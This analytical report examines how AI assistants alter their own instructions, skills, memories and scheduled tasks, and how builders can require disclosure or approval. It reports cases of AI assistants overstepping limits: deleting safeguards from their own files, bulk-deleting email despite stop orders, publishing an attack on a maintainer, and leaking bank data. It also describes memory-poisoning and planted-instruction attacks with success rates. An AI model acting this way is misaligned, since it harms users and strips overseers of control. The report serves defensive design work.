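A changed instruction can affect every later request, because the software loads standing instructions whatever the user asks about, while a wrong fact in memory affects only the answers that draw on it. A changed instruction can also change whether the assistant asks or tells the user about later changes. An assistant that wrongly stores that its user lives in Leeds will still announce its next memory, but if it deletes its instruction to announce memories, the user may not hear about anything it saves from then on.

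With the cost model's invented numbers, an edit that ends notices makes the user lose 0.44 minutes for every later guess about a favourite seller, and 11.75 minutes for every later guess about a heart condition that the assistant would have announced. The total keeps growing until someone restores the rule.

### "If you change this file, tell the user"

OpenClaw spreads an assistant's instructions over several files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AGENTS.md is the main file governing how the assistant behaves, while SOUL.md covers its persona, tone and boundaries. A new assistant starts with the text of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which calls the file "yours to evolve" and includes the rule "If you change this file, tell the user".

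An older copy of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* has the same disclosure rule, along with advice to be careful with external actions, such as emails and tweets, and "bold with internal ones (reading, organizing, learning)". The newer version drops the advice to be bold and includes an instruction to check before taking public or outbound actions that nobody asked for.

The older division works for ordinary tasks, since reading a file is usually harmless and nobody can take back a sent email. It fails for self-edits, because an edit is internal when the assistant makes it but can cause external actions for months. In case (c), the assistant changes a text file on the user's own machine, which it could reasonably regard as organising or learning. Every email it then sends is external, but the edit has already removed the instruction to ask first. The newer wording doesn't cover the edit either,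 because changing a file isn't an outbound action. It would be safer to judge an edit by the most serious action it newly allows.

An assistant could follow the disclosure rule by asking before the edit or by mentioning it afterwards. "I've updated my SOUL.md" would be enough, even if the update removed a safeguard. The rule also covers only SOUL.md, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends keeping operating rules in AGENTS.md. A rule about asking before sending email would normally belong in AGENTS.md, so the assistant could delete it without disclosing the change and still comply with the rule in SOUL.md.

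The assistant can also delete the rule that requires disclosure. The old text is still in its context when it makes the edit, so an obedient assistant would report the deletion. But if the session ends before it sends the report, the next session starts without the rule, and the assistant has no reason to mention the deletion. A smaller edit, such as changing "tell the user" to "tell the user about important changes", could do similar damage because it lets the assistant decide what is important. The product layer should therefore keep a copy of every disclosure rule in a place the assistant can't edit.

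Users can remove safeguards by accident too. The personality guide has a prompt users can paste in to make the assistant rewrite SOUL.md. It includes the instruction "Delete every rule that sounds corporate", meaning any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. A rule about checking before public actions could easily appear in one. A user who pastes the prompt has approved a livelier personality but hasn't seen which rules the assistant will delete, so before saving the file, the assistant should list the lines it plans to remove.

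### An owner who couldn't explain the file

In February 2026, an OpenClaw assistant called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The assistant's anonymous owner later released its SOUL.md file, which The Decoder reprinted in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

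The file includes "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Several other lines match OpenClaw's rewriting prompt almost word for word. The file replaces the older template's advice to ask before acting externally with two prohibitions followed by "Everything else is fair game." But it still has the line about telling the user of any change.

The owner nevertheless wrote that he couldn't say which model had introduced or modified some of the lines. He assumed that the file had drifted after he connected the assistant to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This doesn't prove that the assistant broke the disclosure rule. The owner gave it little day-to-day guidance and may have missed a notice, or written some of the lines himself and forgotten. A version history would have settled the question if it recorded who made each edit. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that the assistant,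 its subagents, its owner and even an attacker can all revise these files.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study of thirteen OpenClaw assistants, gave no assistant permission to write to its own SOUL.md and cited Shambaugh's case as the reason. That suits an experiment, where the file has to stay the same. An ordinary user may want the assistant to suggest improvements, and a builder can allow this by making the suggestion and the edit separate steps.

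### Proposed edits in EvoClaw

EvoClaw, a community add-on for OpenClaw, makes this separation. The assistant logs its experiences, reflects on them at intervals, and writes proposals to add, change or remove a line in SOUL.md. Each proposal contains the exact old text, the new text, a reason and references to the experiences behind it. Every line of the file has a tag. The assistant may never change a line tagged as core, and may change a mutable one only through a proposal.

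In EvoClaw, a governance setting determines what happens to a proposal. In supervised mode, a proposal takes effect only after the user approves it. In advisory mode, edits to certain sections take effect automatically and the rest need approval. In autonomous mode, which is the default, every valid proposal to change a mutable line takes effect without approval, and the user gets only a brief message.

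Parts of EvoClaw's design are worth copying. The change log keeps the text before and after each edit, so a user can see what the assistant deleted. The assistant may not change its own governance level. A script also compares the core lines before and after an edit, and the assistant must undo the edit if the check fails. A builder could protect a disclosure rule by making it a core line.

But EvoClaw relies heavily on the assistant to enforce its own rules. The assistant runs the checking scripts, and the governance level is set in a configuration file in the same workspace. Unless the user protects that file separately, only an instruction stops the assistant from changing it. EvoClaw also encourages edits by requiring an assistant that has reflected five times without proposing anything to ask itself whether it is being "too timid".

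ClawHub's *Openclaw Soul* (2026), a security review of a package that includes EvoClaw, warns that the assistant may keep changing its behaviour "without the user reviewing every change" and recommends the supervised or advisory mode. EvoClaw shows what a proposal can contain, but its documentation reports no test of whether users catch bad edits or assistants obey the limits.

### Skills written from experience

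An assistant can also change how it behaves by writing skills. Some skills are only text, but others include scripts. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) notes that OpenClaw can run these scripts directly on the user's machine without the model inspecting the code.

In several experiments, agents became less safe as they stored experience, even when nobody was attacking them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and save strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before it had any stored strategies, and 54.4% once it had them. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

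The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety had collapsed by round 60. A weekly digest could easily have arrived too late to stop this.

Shao and colleagues also tested tools that agents made for themselves. In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for it. It was then given a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly.

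In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether longer prompts could explain such results. They let agents store experience from harmless web tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. For comparison, they replaced the stored experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that succeeded.

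| Model | No stored experience | Stored experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length made little difference, so the content of the experience must account for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent learns how to proceed from a record of completed tasks, but learns little about when to stop. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless requests more often.

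*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off with skills. Across five models and three sets of tasks, harmless skills raised success on ordinary tasks by 10.3 percentage points and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action by the same amount. In one simulated household, an agent refused to microwave a phone but did so once it had a harmless skill to follow. Skills written by experts had a similar effect. When agents spent 100 steps improving their skills on harmless tasks, unsafe actions rose by a further 4.9 points.

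These experiments mostly used small or older models, and they measured responses to harmful requests, which many users will never make. Still, they show a limit of disclosure, because a user could read and approve every one of these skills, finding nothing wrong, and the assistant would still become less cautious. The builder therefore has to repeat its safety tests on the assistant with its accumulated skills, and check risky actions when the assistant attempts them. In tests on one model, Zhang and colleagues added a check before each tool call, which cut the rate of unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points but also lost part of the gain on ordinary tasks.

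Disclosure is more useful when the skill itself contains a harmful step. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a programming assistant for a script that sends local environment files, which often contain passwords, to a team server. The user also asks it to save the script as the standard convention. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project, and the assistant sets up the same transfer.

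To test this, Mao and colleagues gave agents nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skills. They tried 21 combinations of agent and learning method, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, all running the same mid-sized model. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm there fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so the result mainly applies to assistants that have already done something harmful.

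A notice about a skill should name the files the skill reads, the commands it runs and where it sends data. The skill's name alone wouldn't help, because unsafe steps can look legitimate. In the OpenClaw tests, a model gave the unsafe steps an average of 3.9 out of 5 for how legitimate they would look to a reviewer. If a skill just records steps the user has watched, telling the user is enough. The assistant should ask first if the skill sends data elsewhere, uses stored credentials or adds code that will run without another check.

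Mao and colleagues also tried software that removes unsafe steps when the agent writes a skill and ranks skills by risk when the agent looks for one to use. On OpenClaw, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut completion of harmless tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A less strict version reduced harm to 5.3% and task completion only to 52.0%. A builder could use such checks to decide which skills to show the user.

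### Instructions that disappear

An assistant can also lose an instruction without anyone deciding to delete it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw assistant to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in Yue's real inbox the assistant began deleting messages in bulk. It ignored several orders to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

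In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of a conversation that has grown too long for the context. The real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. Yue wasn't sure this was the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the assistant's files, but thought she might have missed one.

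Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with a smaller model in *Lost in Context Compaction*. The agent deleted no email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email without approval in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions, so a reminder helps but doesn't replace a block on deletion.

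Compaction seems especially likely to remove this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real programming sessions and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can finish its task without these instructions, so the loss may go unnoticed until the agent does something the user had ruled out.

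Yue's instruction existed only in the conversation, so losing it wasn't strictly a change to persistent state. But a process that tidies stored memories can cause the same kind of loss. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, such a process kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. OpenClaw's limit on how much a nightly rewrite may remove wouldn't catch the loss of a one-line instruction to ask first.

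The model can't report this loss because it may have no trace of the instruction after compaction, so the product layer has to prevent it. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's limits from the conversation and attach them to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the limits, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) also recommends pinning such limits so that compaction can't remove them. The assistant could show the user the pinned list before starting a long task, so that the user could spot any limit the program had missed.

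### Email without asking

In case (c), the assistant needs prior approval from whoever had the authority to set the rule, and that person should see the old wording beside the new. If the assistant thinks of the change while working alone, the old rule stays in force until that person approves the change.

Sometimes the user has already given approval in conversation. If the user says "you don't have to ask before replying to my sister", the assistant can save that exception and confirm it in its reply. It shouldn't generalise the remark into "send routine email without asking".

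An edit that makes the assistant ask more often can take effect at once, with a notice to the principal, because the worst likely result is some unnecessary questions. But some edits that look stricter actually permit more. For example, if "ask before emailing clients" replaces "ask before sending any email", the assistant can now email everyone else without asking. The assistant should ask for approval whenever the new wording permits something the old wording didn't, or when it can't tell whether it does.

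The same treatment should apply to any edit that weakens a disclosure rule, whichever file it is in. The product's software can enforce this by keeping the last approved version of the instructions where the assistant can't write to it, and comparing it with the current version at the start of each session. If a line was removed without approval, the software should restore it before the model reads the file and show the user what was missing. The software should also hold outgoing email until the user approves it, because a model can ignore an instruction that is still in the file.

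## Scheduled tasks and other work the assistant sets for itself

An edited instruction has no effect until the assistant next starts work, but a scheduled task makes the assistant start, perhaps while the user is asleep and can't stop a run that goes wrong. The user then depends on what they learned before the run and what the assistant reports afterwards.

### The parts of a scheduled task

A scheduled task has a trigger, stored instructions, permissions and a destination for the result. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their unread email every Monday at 8 a.m. The product layer stores the request. Each Monday at eight, it starts the model and passes it the request, much as if the user had just typed it. The model reads the mailbox using access the user granted earlier, and the product layer sends the summary to the user's phone.

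Each part can change while the others stay the same. A user who moves the summary to Friday changes only the trigger. In Claude Code, a user can keep a repeating task's instructions in a file named `loop.md`, and Anthropic notes that edits to the file take effect on the next run. A task can also run a skill by name. If the assistant later rewrites that skill, the task will do something different even though its entry in the task list looks the same.

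A scheduled task's permissions can change even if its wording stays the same. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that users can share a task through a link, which passes on the instructions and schedule but no access to accounts. The recipient's copy uses the recipient's own apps, so the same request to summarise recent spending would open a different person's records. A single user could have a similar problem if they let an assistant send email for one purpose, because an older task that could previously only read email might then be able to send it too.

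The audience for a task's results can change without any edit to the task. If a task posts to a Slack channel, people who join the channel later can usually read what it posts. So the product layer should store all the parts of the task as the user last approved them, including any file or skill the instructions refer to, and compare them with the current versions before each run.

### How products confirm and end tasks

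ChatGPT users can create a task on the Scheduled page or ask for one in conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes "Let me know when my package is delivered", and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of their Gmail and confirms this in the chat. The user hadn't mentioned Gmail or how often to check, so they learn both from the confirmation.

Google's Gemini app has a similar feature called scheduled actions (Citron, 2025). When the feature reached Android, 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out Scheduled Actions on Android* reported that Gemini confirmed each action and enabled it automatically, showing a card with a "Pause" button. Claude Code confirms how often a task will run and gives the task an ID. If it can't schedule the requested interval, such as 90 minutes, it picks the nearest one it can and tells the user.

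The table compares ChatGPT's tasks with those in Claude Code and Gemini Spark. Gemini Spark is a separate Google feature, which Google describes in *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini Spark | Claude Code, within a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users find their tasks | Scheduled page | Schedules page | In a list that Claude shows on request |
| Active tasks allowed | 3 to 15 on the main plans | 50 | 50 |
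| What can stop a task, besides pausing or cancelling it | Inactivity, a pending approval, deleting the chat | Deleting the task's thread, turning Spark off | Seven days passing, closing the session |

Recurring tasks in Claude Code expire after seven days. The task runs one last time and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten task can continue. Users who need a task to last longer can schedule it outside the session. An expiry date protects people who don't read notices, because a forgotten task ends without any action from them.

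### Tasks the user didn't request

When someone connects a financial account to ChatGPT Finances, the product may add a task called "Weekly finances update". Existing users may receive a one-time notification, and anyone can pause or delete the task. But a person who connects an account to ask about a budget hasn't asked for a weekly report. OpenAI could get approval with little interruption by adding a tick box to the screen where the user connects the account. An early version of ChatGPT's tasks did something similar in conversation, where it could suggest tasks based on what the user had said, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Tasks can start taking over your calendar*.

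OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, have more freedom to find their own work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they can take on ongoing responsibilities and "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The dot monitors the price without being asked and waits for approval only before requesting the refund, because that step affects someone else.

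OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. These controls are useful, but a user who gives a dot a broad goal can't predict every recurring check it will set up. The dot should list each recurring check and the accounts it reads, so that the user can cancel one without pausing everything.

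If a user starts a repeating task in Claude Code without giving an interval, Claude picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run, and the software prints the delay and the reason. Claude doesn't need approval for each delay, because the user has already approved the work. If the user gives neither an interval nor instructions, a built-in prompt limits Claude to unfinished work from the conversation, the current pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and some tidying up. Claude can take irreversible steps only to continue something the conversation already authorised.

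An assistant may be able to give itself regular work without creating a new schedule. OpenClaw, for example, already wakes its assistant at regular intervals, so the assistant could add "review the bank account on the first of the month" to a file it reads on waking, and the list of scheduled tasks would not change. Builders should therefore treat any stored instruction to start work later as a scheduled task, whichever file it is in.

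### Creation, runs and endings

An assistant can tell the user when it creates a task and whenever the task runs, changes, fails or expires. For some tasks, doing all of this would produce far too many messages. ChatGPT tasks that respond to events, such as incoming email, can run up to 720 times a day in total for one user.

When a user asks for a weekly summary, the assistant can confirm in one line that it has created the task, and that is enough. The summary shows that the task ran, and a user who relies on it will probably notice if it doesn't arrive. But a task that reports only when something changes, such as the check for a parcel, needs a failure notice, because a user who hears nothing can't tell whether the parcel hasn't arrived or the check has stopped working. Gemini Spark skips a run if the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks running, and ChatGPT may pause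 a task that is inactive or needs the user to do something.

The assistant also needs a record of why a task stopped. *When questioned, ChatGPT explicitly acknowledged that it could not determine why* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) contains an account of a recurring ChatGPT task that last ran on 16 October. The next day ChatGPT found the task disabled and couldn't tell whether the user, an automatic process or a fault was responsible. This is only an anecdote, and ChatGPT wrote the account itself, but a log with the time and cause of every pause would have answered the question.

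A one-off reminder mostly needs a clear confirmation of the date and time, since the user will see the reminder when it arrives. The confirmation should also mention anything that could keep the reminder from appearing. A reminder set within a Claude Code session appears only while the program is running. If the user sets one for 3 p.m., closes the session at 2 and resumes it at 4, Claude Code doesn't restore the reminder. The assistant should say when it sets the reminder that the session has to stay open, and the product layer should report any missed reminders when the user comes back.

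An assistant that makes recurring purchases should notify the user before each one, because a receipt can arrive too late to prevent a loss. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes ChatGPT's Wallet as a way to complete purchases with the user's approval. That works well for a single purchase, but asking for approval of every monthly coffee order removes much of the convenience, and the user may stop reading the prompts after several identical orders. The user could instead approve the item, seller, maximum price and end date once. The assistant would then send a notice the day before each order, with the price and a button to skip it, and ask for approval again if anything fell outside those limits. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

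### The bank review that went to Slack

In October 2026, Business Insider reported that a technology executive had asked an AI agent for a monthly review of his bank accounts. The agent posted the first review, including his balances and largest expenses, in his company's Slack. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a press release from the AI research institute Mila, summarises the story. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, identifies the executive as Shane Mac and the agent as Grok Bot, and says the leak happened after agents shared one cloud computer.

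Mac had set up the review, so he would have learned nothing new from a message such as "Monthly bank review created". He needed to know where the report would go. If the shared computer was the cause, the instructions may have been sensible, and the problem may have come from access that another agent needed for its own work. Cancelling the task after the first report couldn't undo what his colleagues had already seen.

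A confirmation can include the destination only if the software fixes it in advance, rather than letting the model choose where to post during the run. Builders should therefore store the destination as a setting the model can't change, with a private conversation as the default.

A trial run could also help, but only if it doesn't send anything. Gemini Spark lets users run a new schedule immediately to test it. If Mac had done this with a task that posted to the real destination, the test would have leaked his balances. A safer trial would show the user the finished report and where it would go.

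The software can also hold the message for approval. In ChatGPT, a task may pause until the user reviews an action that sends a message. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that, by default, agents in business workspaces need human approval for actions that write data, though an agent's author can change this. A similar check might have stopped the Slack post, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from opening the bank records, because reading isn't a write action.

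### Whether an easy cancellation is enough

One view is that creating a schedule needs only a notice, because nothing happens until the first run and a user who cancels before then undoes the change completely. This argument works well for a weekly news summary, where the worst likely result is one unwanted message.

The opposing view is that a schedule is a series of future actions, so the assistant needs the same approval for it as for the actions themselves. Someone who lets an assistant read their bank records this afternoon hasn't agreed to let it read them every month. The user may also be offline when the task runs, and Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that they may then be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended task.

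How long the user has to cancel can also depend on chance. If the assistant creates the monthly review on the 2nd, the user has almost a month to see the notice, but they may have only a few hours if it does so on the evening of the 31st.

Repeated notices reduce the number of unwanted runs, but they don't prevent the first one. Suppose some users don't want a monthly review, have a 50% chance of reading each message about it, and cancel it as soon as they read one. If the assistant sends a notice only when it creates the task, half of these users never find out, and the average over a year is six unwanted reviews per user. If the assistant also sends a message with every review, the average falls to about one. The real average would probably be higher than that, because people who ignore one message are likely to ignore the next. With either approach, half of these users get at least one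 review they didn't want.

Whether the assistant should give notice or get approval depends on what the first run can do. Notice is enough if the run only reads public information or material the user has already agreed to let the assistant read regularly, and reports privately to the user. If the run opens private records for a new purpose, spends money or sends something to other people, the assistant should get approval before it creates the schedule. A user's request counts as approval for what they asked for, but not for details they never mentioned, such as a public destination for a private report.

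### The monthly bank review

In case (d), the user asked for help with a budget, and the monthly review was the assistant's idea. The assistant should propose the task and create it only if the user agrees. For example, it could offer to read last month's transactions in one named account on the first of each month, starting on 1 January, and post a summary only in the same conversation. The proposal should say that the task would end after six reviews unless the user renewed it.

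If the user agrees, the software should limit the task to reading that account. Each review can serve as its own notice, but the alert on the user's phone should say only that the review is ready, because other people may see the screen. The assistant should also tell the user when a review fails. Adding an account, sending the summary elsewhere or allowing the task to move money would each need new approval.

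If the user leaves two reviews unopened, the software should pause the task and tell them. If they disconnect the account, it should delete the task. Otherwise the reviews could start again when the user reconnects the account for another reason.

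## Changes prompted by outside content

When a scheduled task checks a user's email overnight, the assistant reads text that other people wrote, and some of it can end up in memory. After reading a seller's message, the assistant might store "prefers this seller", though the user has never expressed a preference. The entry would read the same if the user had stated that preference or the assistant had inferred it from past purchases.

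The provenance of a write is the source of its content, which may be the user, the assistant's inference, or outside material. Provenance can change how the assistant should disclose the write even when the stored words are identical. In the expected-loss model, a notice was the best choice for an inferred favourite seller because there was only a 10% chance that the user would object. If the preference came from the seller's website instead, the chance of an objection might be 90%. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the expected loss would then be 9 minutes with silence, 4.6 with a notice, and 3 with a request for approval. Asking for approval is better than a notice when the chance of an objection is above about 12%.

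### How often assistants store planted memories

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models current in spring 2026. They took 700 ordinary documents, such as news articles, court decisions and emails, and added text designed to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. The assistant then had to answer an ordinary question about each document. In 500 cases, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances. In the other 200, it was meant to change how the assistant used its tools.

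The table gives percentages for the 500, with the model saving memories itself. "With defences" means the researchers told the model not to save memories from outside content and marked the document as untrusted. The last column covers new conversations on a related topic, after the software had loaded the false memory.

| Model | Stored | Stored with defences | Influenced a later conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
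| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 16.0 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.8 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 3.4 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 68.2 | 85 |

All six models stored fewer false memories when a separate memory manager decided what to keep, though the rate still ranged from 13.6% to 86.4%. The models differed most on memories meant to change tool use. When saving memories themselves, Claude stored 6.5% of these and GPT-5.4 stored 97%. When such a memory was in context during a related task, the models acted on it, or tried to, in 60% to 89% of cases.

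Planted memories had little effect on unrelated conversations. The memory manager retrieved false preferences and beliefs for 90% to 95% of related questions but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. A false memory about insurance might therefore have no effect for months, then influence the assistant's advice when the user is choosing a policy.

The researchers also tested some of the successful attacks through the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Because the researchers used only attacks that had already worked, these figures show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

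One defence, a simple instruction not to save memories from outside content, left the rate above 85% for four of the six models. An automatically refined instruction cut it to 6.2% or less for every model, while the models still saved what users asked them to. But when the attack could adapt to that instruction, Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Telling the model which text to distrust helps, but the product layer also needs to control what enters memory.

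### Companies that plant favourable memories

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were already trying to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of marketing. Their websites offered "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company favourably in future conversations.

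Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, not memories that assistants stored, and it says some behaviours reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer work. The findings still show that planting memories appeals to ordinary companies as well as criminals, and that free tools make it easy.

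These links also expose a weakness in simple source labels. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that labels memories by how their content arrived. Messages from the user count as trusted, while web pages and tool results don't. A request filled in by a link arrives as a user message, so it could be labeled trusted. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting memory, separates typed text from pasted text and treats pasted text as untrusted. Builders should treat text from a link the same way.

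Microsoft advises users to delete any memories they don't remember creating. This advice is hard to follow because users ask for few of the memories an assistant saves, as the donated ChatGPT data showed, so most unfamiliar entries would be ordinary. People may also be wrong about what they contributed. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that its 184 participants misremembered which ideas and texts they had produced alone and which with AI. A list of memories would be much easier to check if each entry included its source.

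### Silence and the model's own account

Users discover some bad entries in the assistant's memory because it does something odd. But someone who plants an entry can choose one whose effects look normal, such as a recommendation that appears to come from careful research. A record of the change won't help much on its own, because the user has no reason to look at it.

A notice from the model may not help either, since a model that has mistaken a document's claim for the user's preference will report it as the user's preference. When Claude stored a false memory in Pulipaka's tests, it typically began its reply with "Memory saved!" and carried on with the task without saying where the memory came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) says such mistakes can happen because a model takes in the user's messages and outside documents as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell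 which part came from where. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that assistants' replies often gave no sign of a planted memory. They called for source labels, user confirmation of sensitive writes, and logs.

Even models that reject a planted memory may not tell the user. In two of Pulipaka's examples, one from GPT-5.5 and one from Kimi, the model recognised the attempt in its private reasoning, then answered the question without mentioning it. When Claude stored no false preference or belief, its reply openly rejected the attempt 42% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. A rejected attempt doesn't change persistent state, so a rule about disclosing changes wouldn't cover it. The assistant should mention it anyway, because the user may want to stop trusting the website it came from, and the same text might succeed with another assistant.

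### Source labels

The product layer is better placed to name the source, because it loaded the pages, files and messages into the context. In *Utility Under Attack*, the software that requests a write can lower a memory's trust level but can't raise it above the software's own. This prevents a model from relabeling a web page's claim as a statement by the user. The trust level doesn't show whether the claim is true, since a website can be right when a user is wrong.

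The product layer has a record of what the model read before a write, but not of which part prompted the write. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy after the assistant has read three restaurant websites. Under a cautious rule, the software would label the allergy as outside material and ask the user to approve something they had just said. To avoid this, the software could require the model to identify the user's message that supports the entry, then check that the user typed it. If the model can't identify one, the entry keeps the outside label.

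Labels also have to stay attached when a background process rewrites memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this process can turn something the assistant read into apparent user history and erase its source. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the memory system Mem0 received a planted claim that someone had become an administrator and recorded it as a dated fact. An agent relying on that record granted every request that exceeded the person's real access. A developer who inspected the memory couldn't have seen that the claim was unverified. The paper recommends keeping the original phrasing, such as "a message said that". When a process merges several entries, the result should carry the label of the least trusted one.

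A request for approval can be short: "A page on this seller's website suggested saving that you prefer this seller. You didn't say this. Discard or save?" The product layer should write everything except the quoted entry, and display the entry as plain text with no working links, since an outsider may have chosen its words. In *PerMIT*, untrusted text becomes a trusted memory only after the software displays it and the user confirms it. The software then copies exactly what it displayed into a new entry, so the saved text matches what the user approved.

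### Whether people catch planted entries

There appears to be no published test of whether ordinary users catch planted memories when an assistant displays those memories. Pulipaka and colleagues list user review among the defences they did not systematically evaluate.

The closest evidence comes from *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which tested an agent that works with office software. The agent was given 60 malicious instructions, and 13 got past two automatic filters into its provisional memory. Human reviewers then removed all 13. This is encouraging, but the reviewers were checking the memory as a task in itself, and the published examples were blatant, such as an instruction never to ask before deleting old versions of files. The instructions also came through the chat, not from a document.

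In a separate test, experienced reviewers took about 8 seconds per entry when software highlighted suspicious phrases, compared with 72 seconds using a spreadsheet. A user with a few new memories a week could review them all, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that an agent in constant use might produce thousands of memory events a day.

Other studies suggest that users would approve many plausible entries. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they had missed a hidden defect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who judged each action separately approved about 40% of those seven. When participants first wrote their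 own rules, about 60% were allowed, mostly because participants had chosen to be asked about those actions and then approved them.

Neither study involved planted memories, and users may find a prompt easier to judge if it names the source. They would only have to decide whether they want a seller's website to set their preferences, rather than find a hidden defect. But this advantage is untested, and it would weaken if prompts came so often that users got used to them.

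If users approve 40% of unwanted entries, the loss from asking in the seller example rises from 3 minutes to 3.9, which is still less than the loss from a notice. But discarding the entry without asking is better than either, unless the entry would save at least 39 minutes for a user who wanted it. A builder should therefore reserve approval requests for entries that are likely to be useful, and reject preferences that come only from a company's marketing. The assistant can mention the rejection in its reply.

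### Reading without obeying

A stricter rule might make assistants less useful, because much of what users want them to remember comes from outside content. Someone who forwards a hotel booking expects the assistant to know the check-in date later. If the assistant asked before saving every detail in every email, users would soon stop reading the prompts.

The builder can avoid most of these prompts by storing outside facts as statements attributed to their source. "The hotel's email says check-in is at 3 p.m." doesn't describe what the user wants or instruct the assistant, so a record is enough. The assistant should ask first if outside content leads it to save a claim about the user, a skill or a scheduled task. *memorywire* (2026), a protocol for memory systems, can hold a write until someone approves it, but this setting is off by default.

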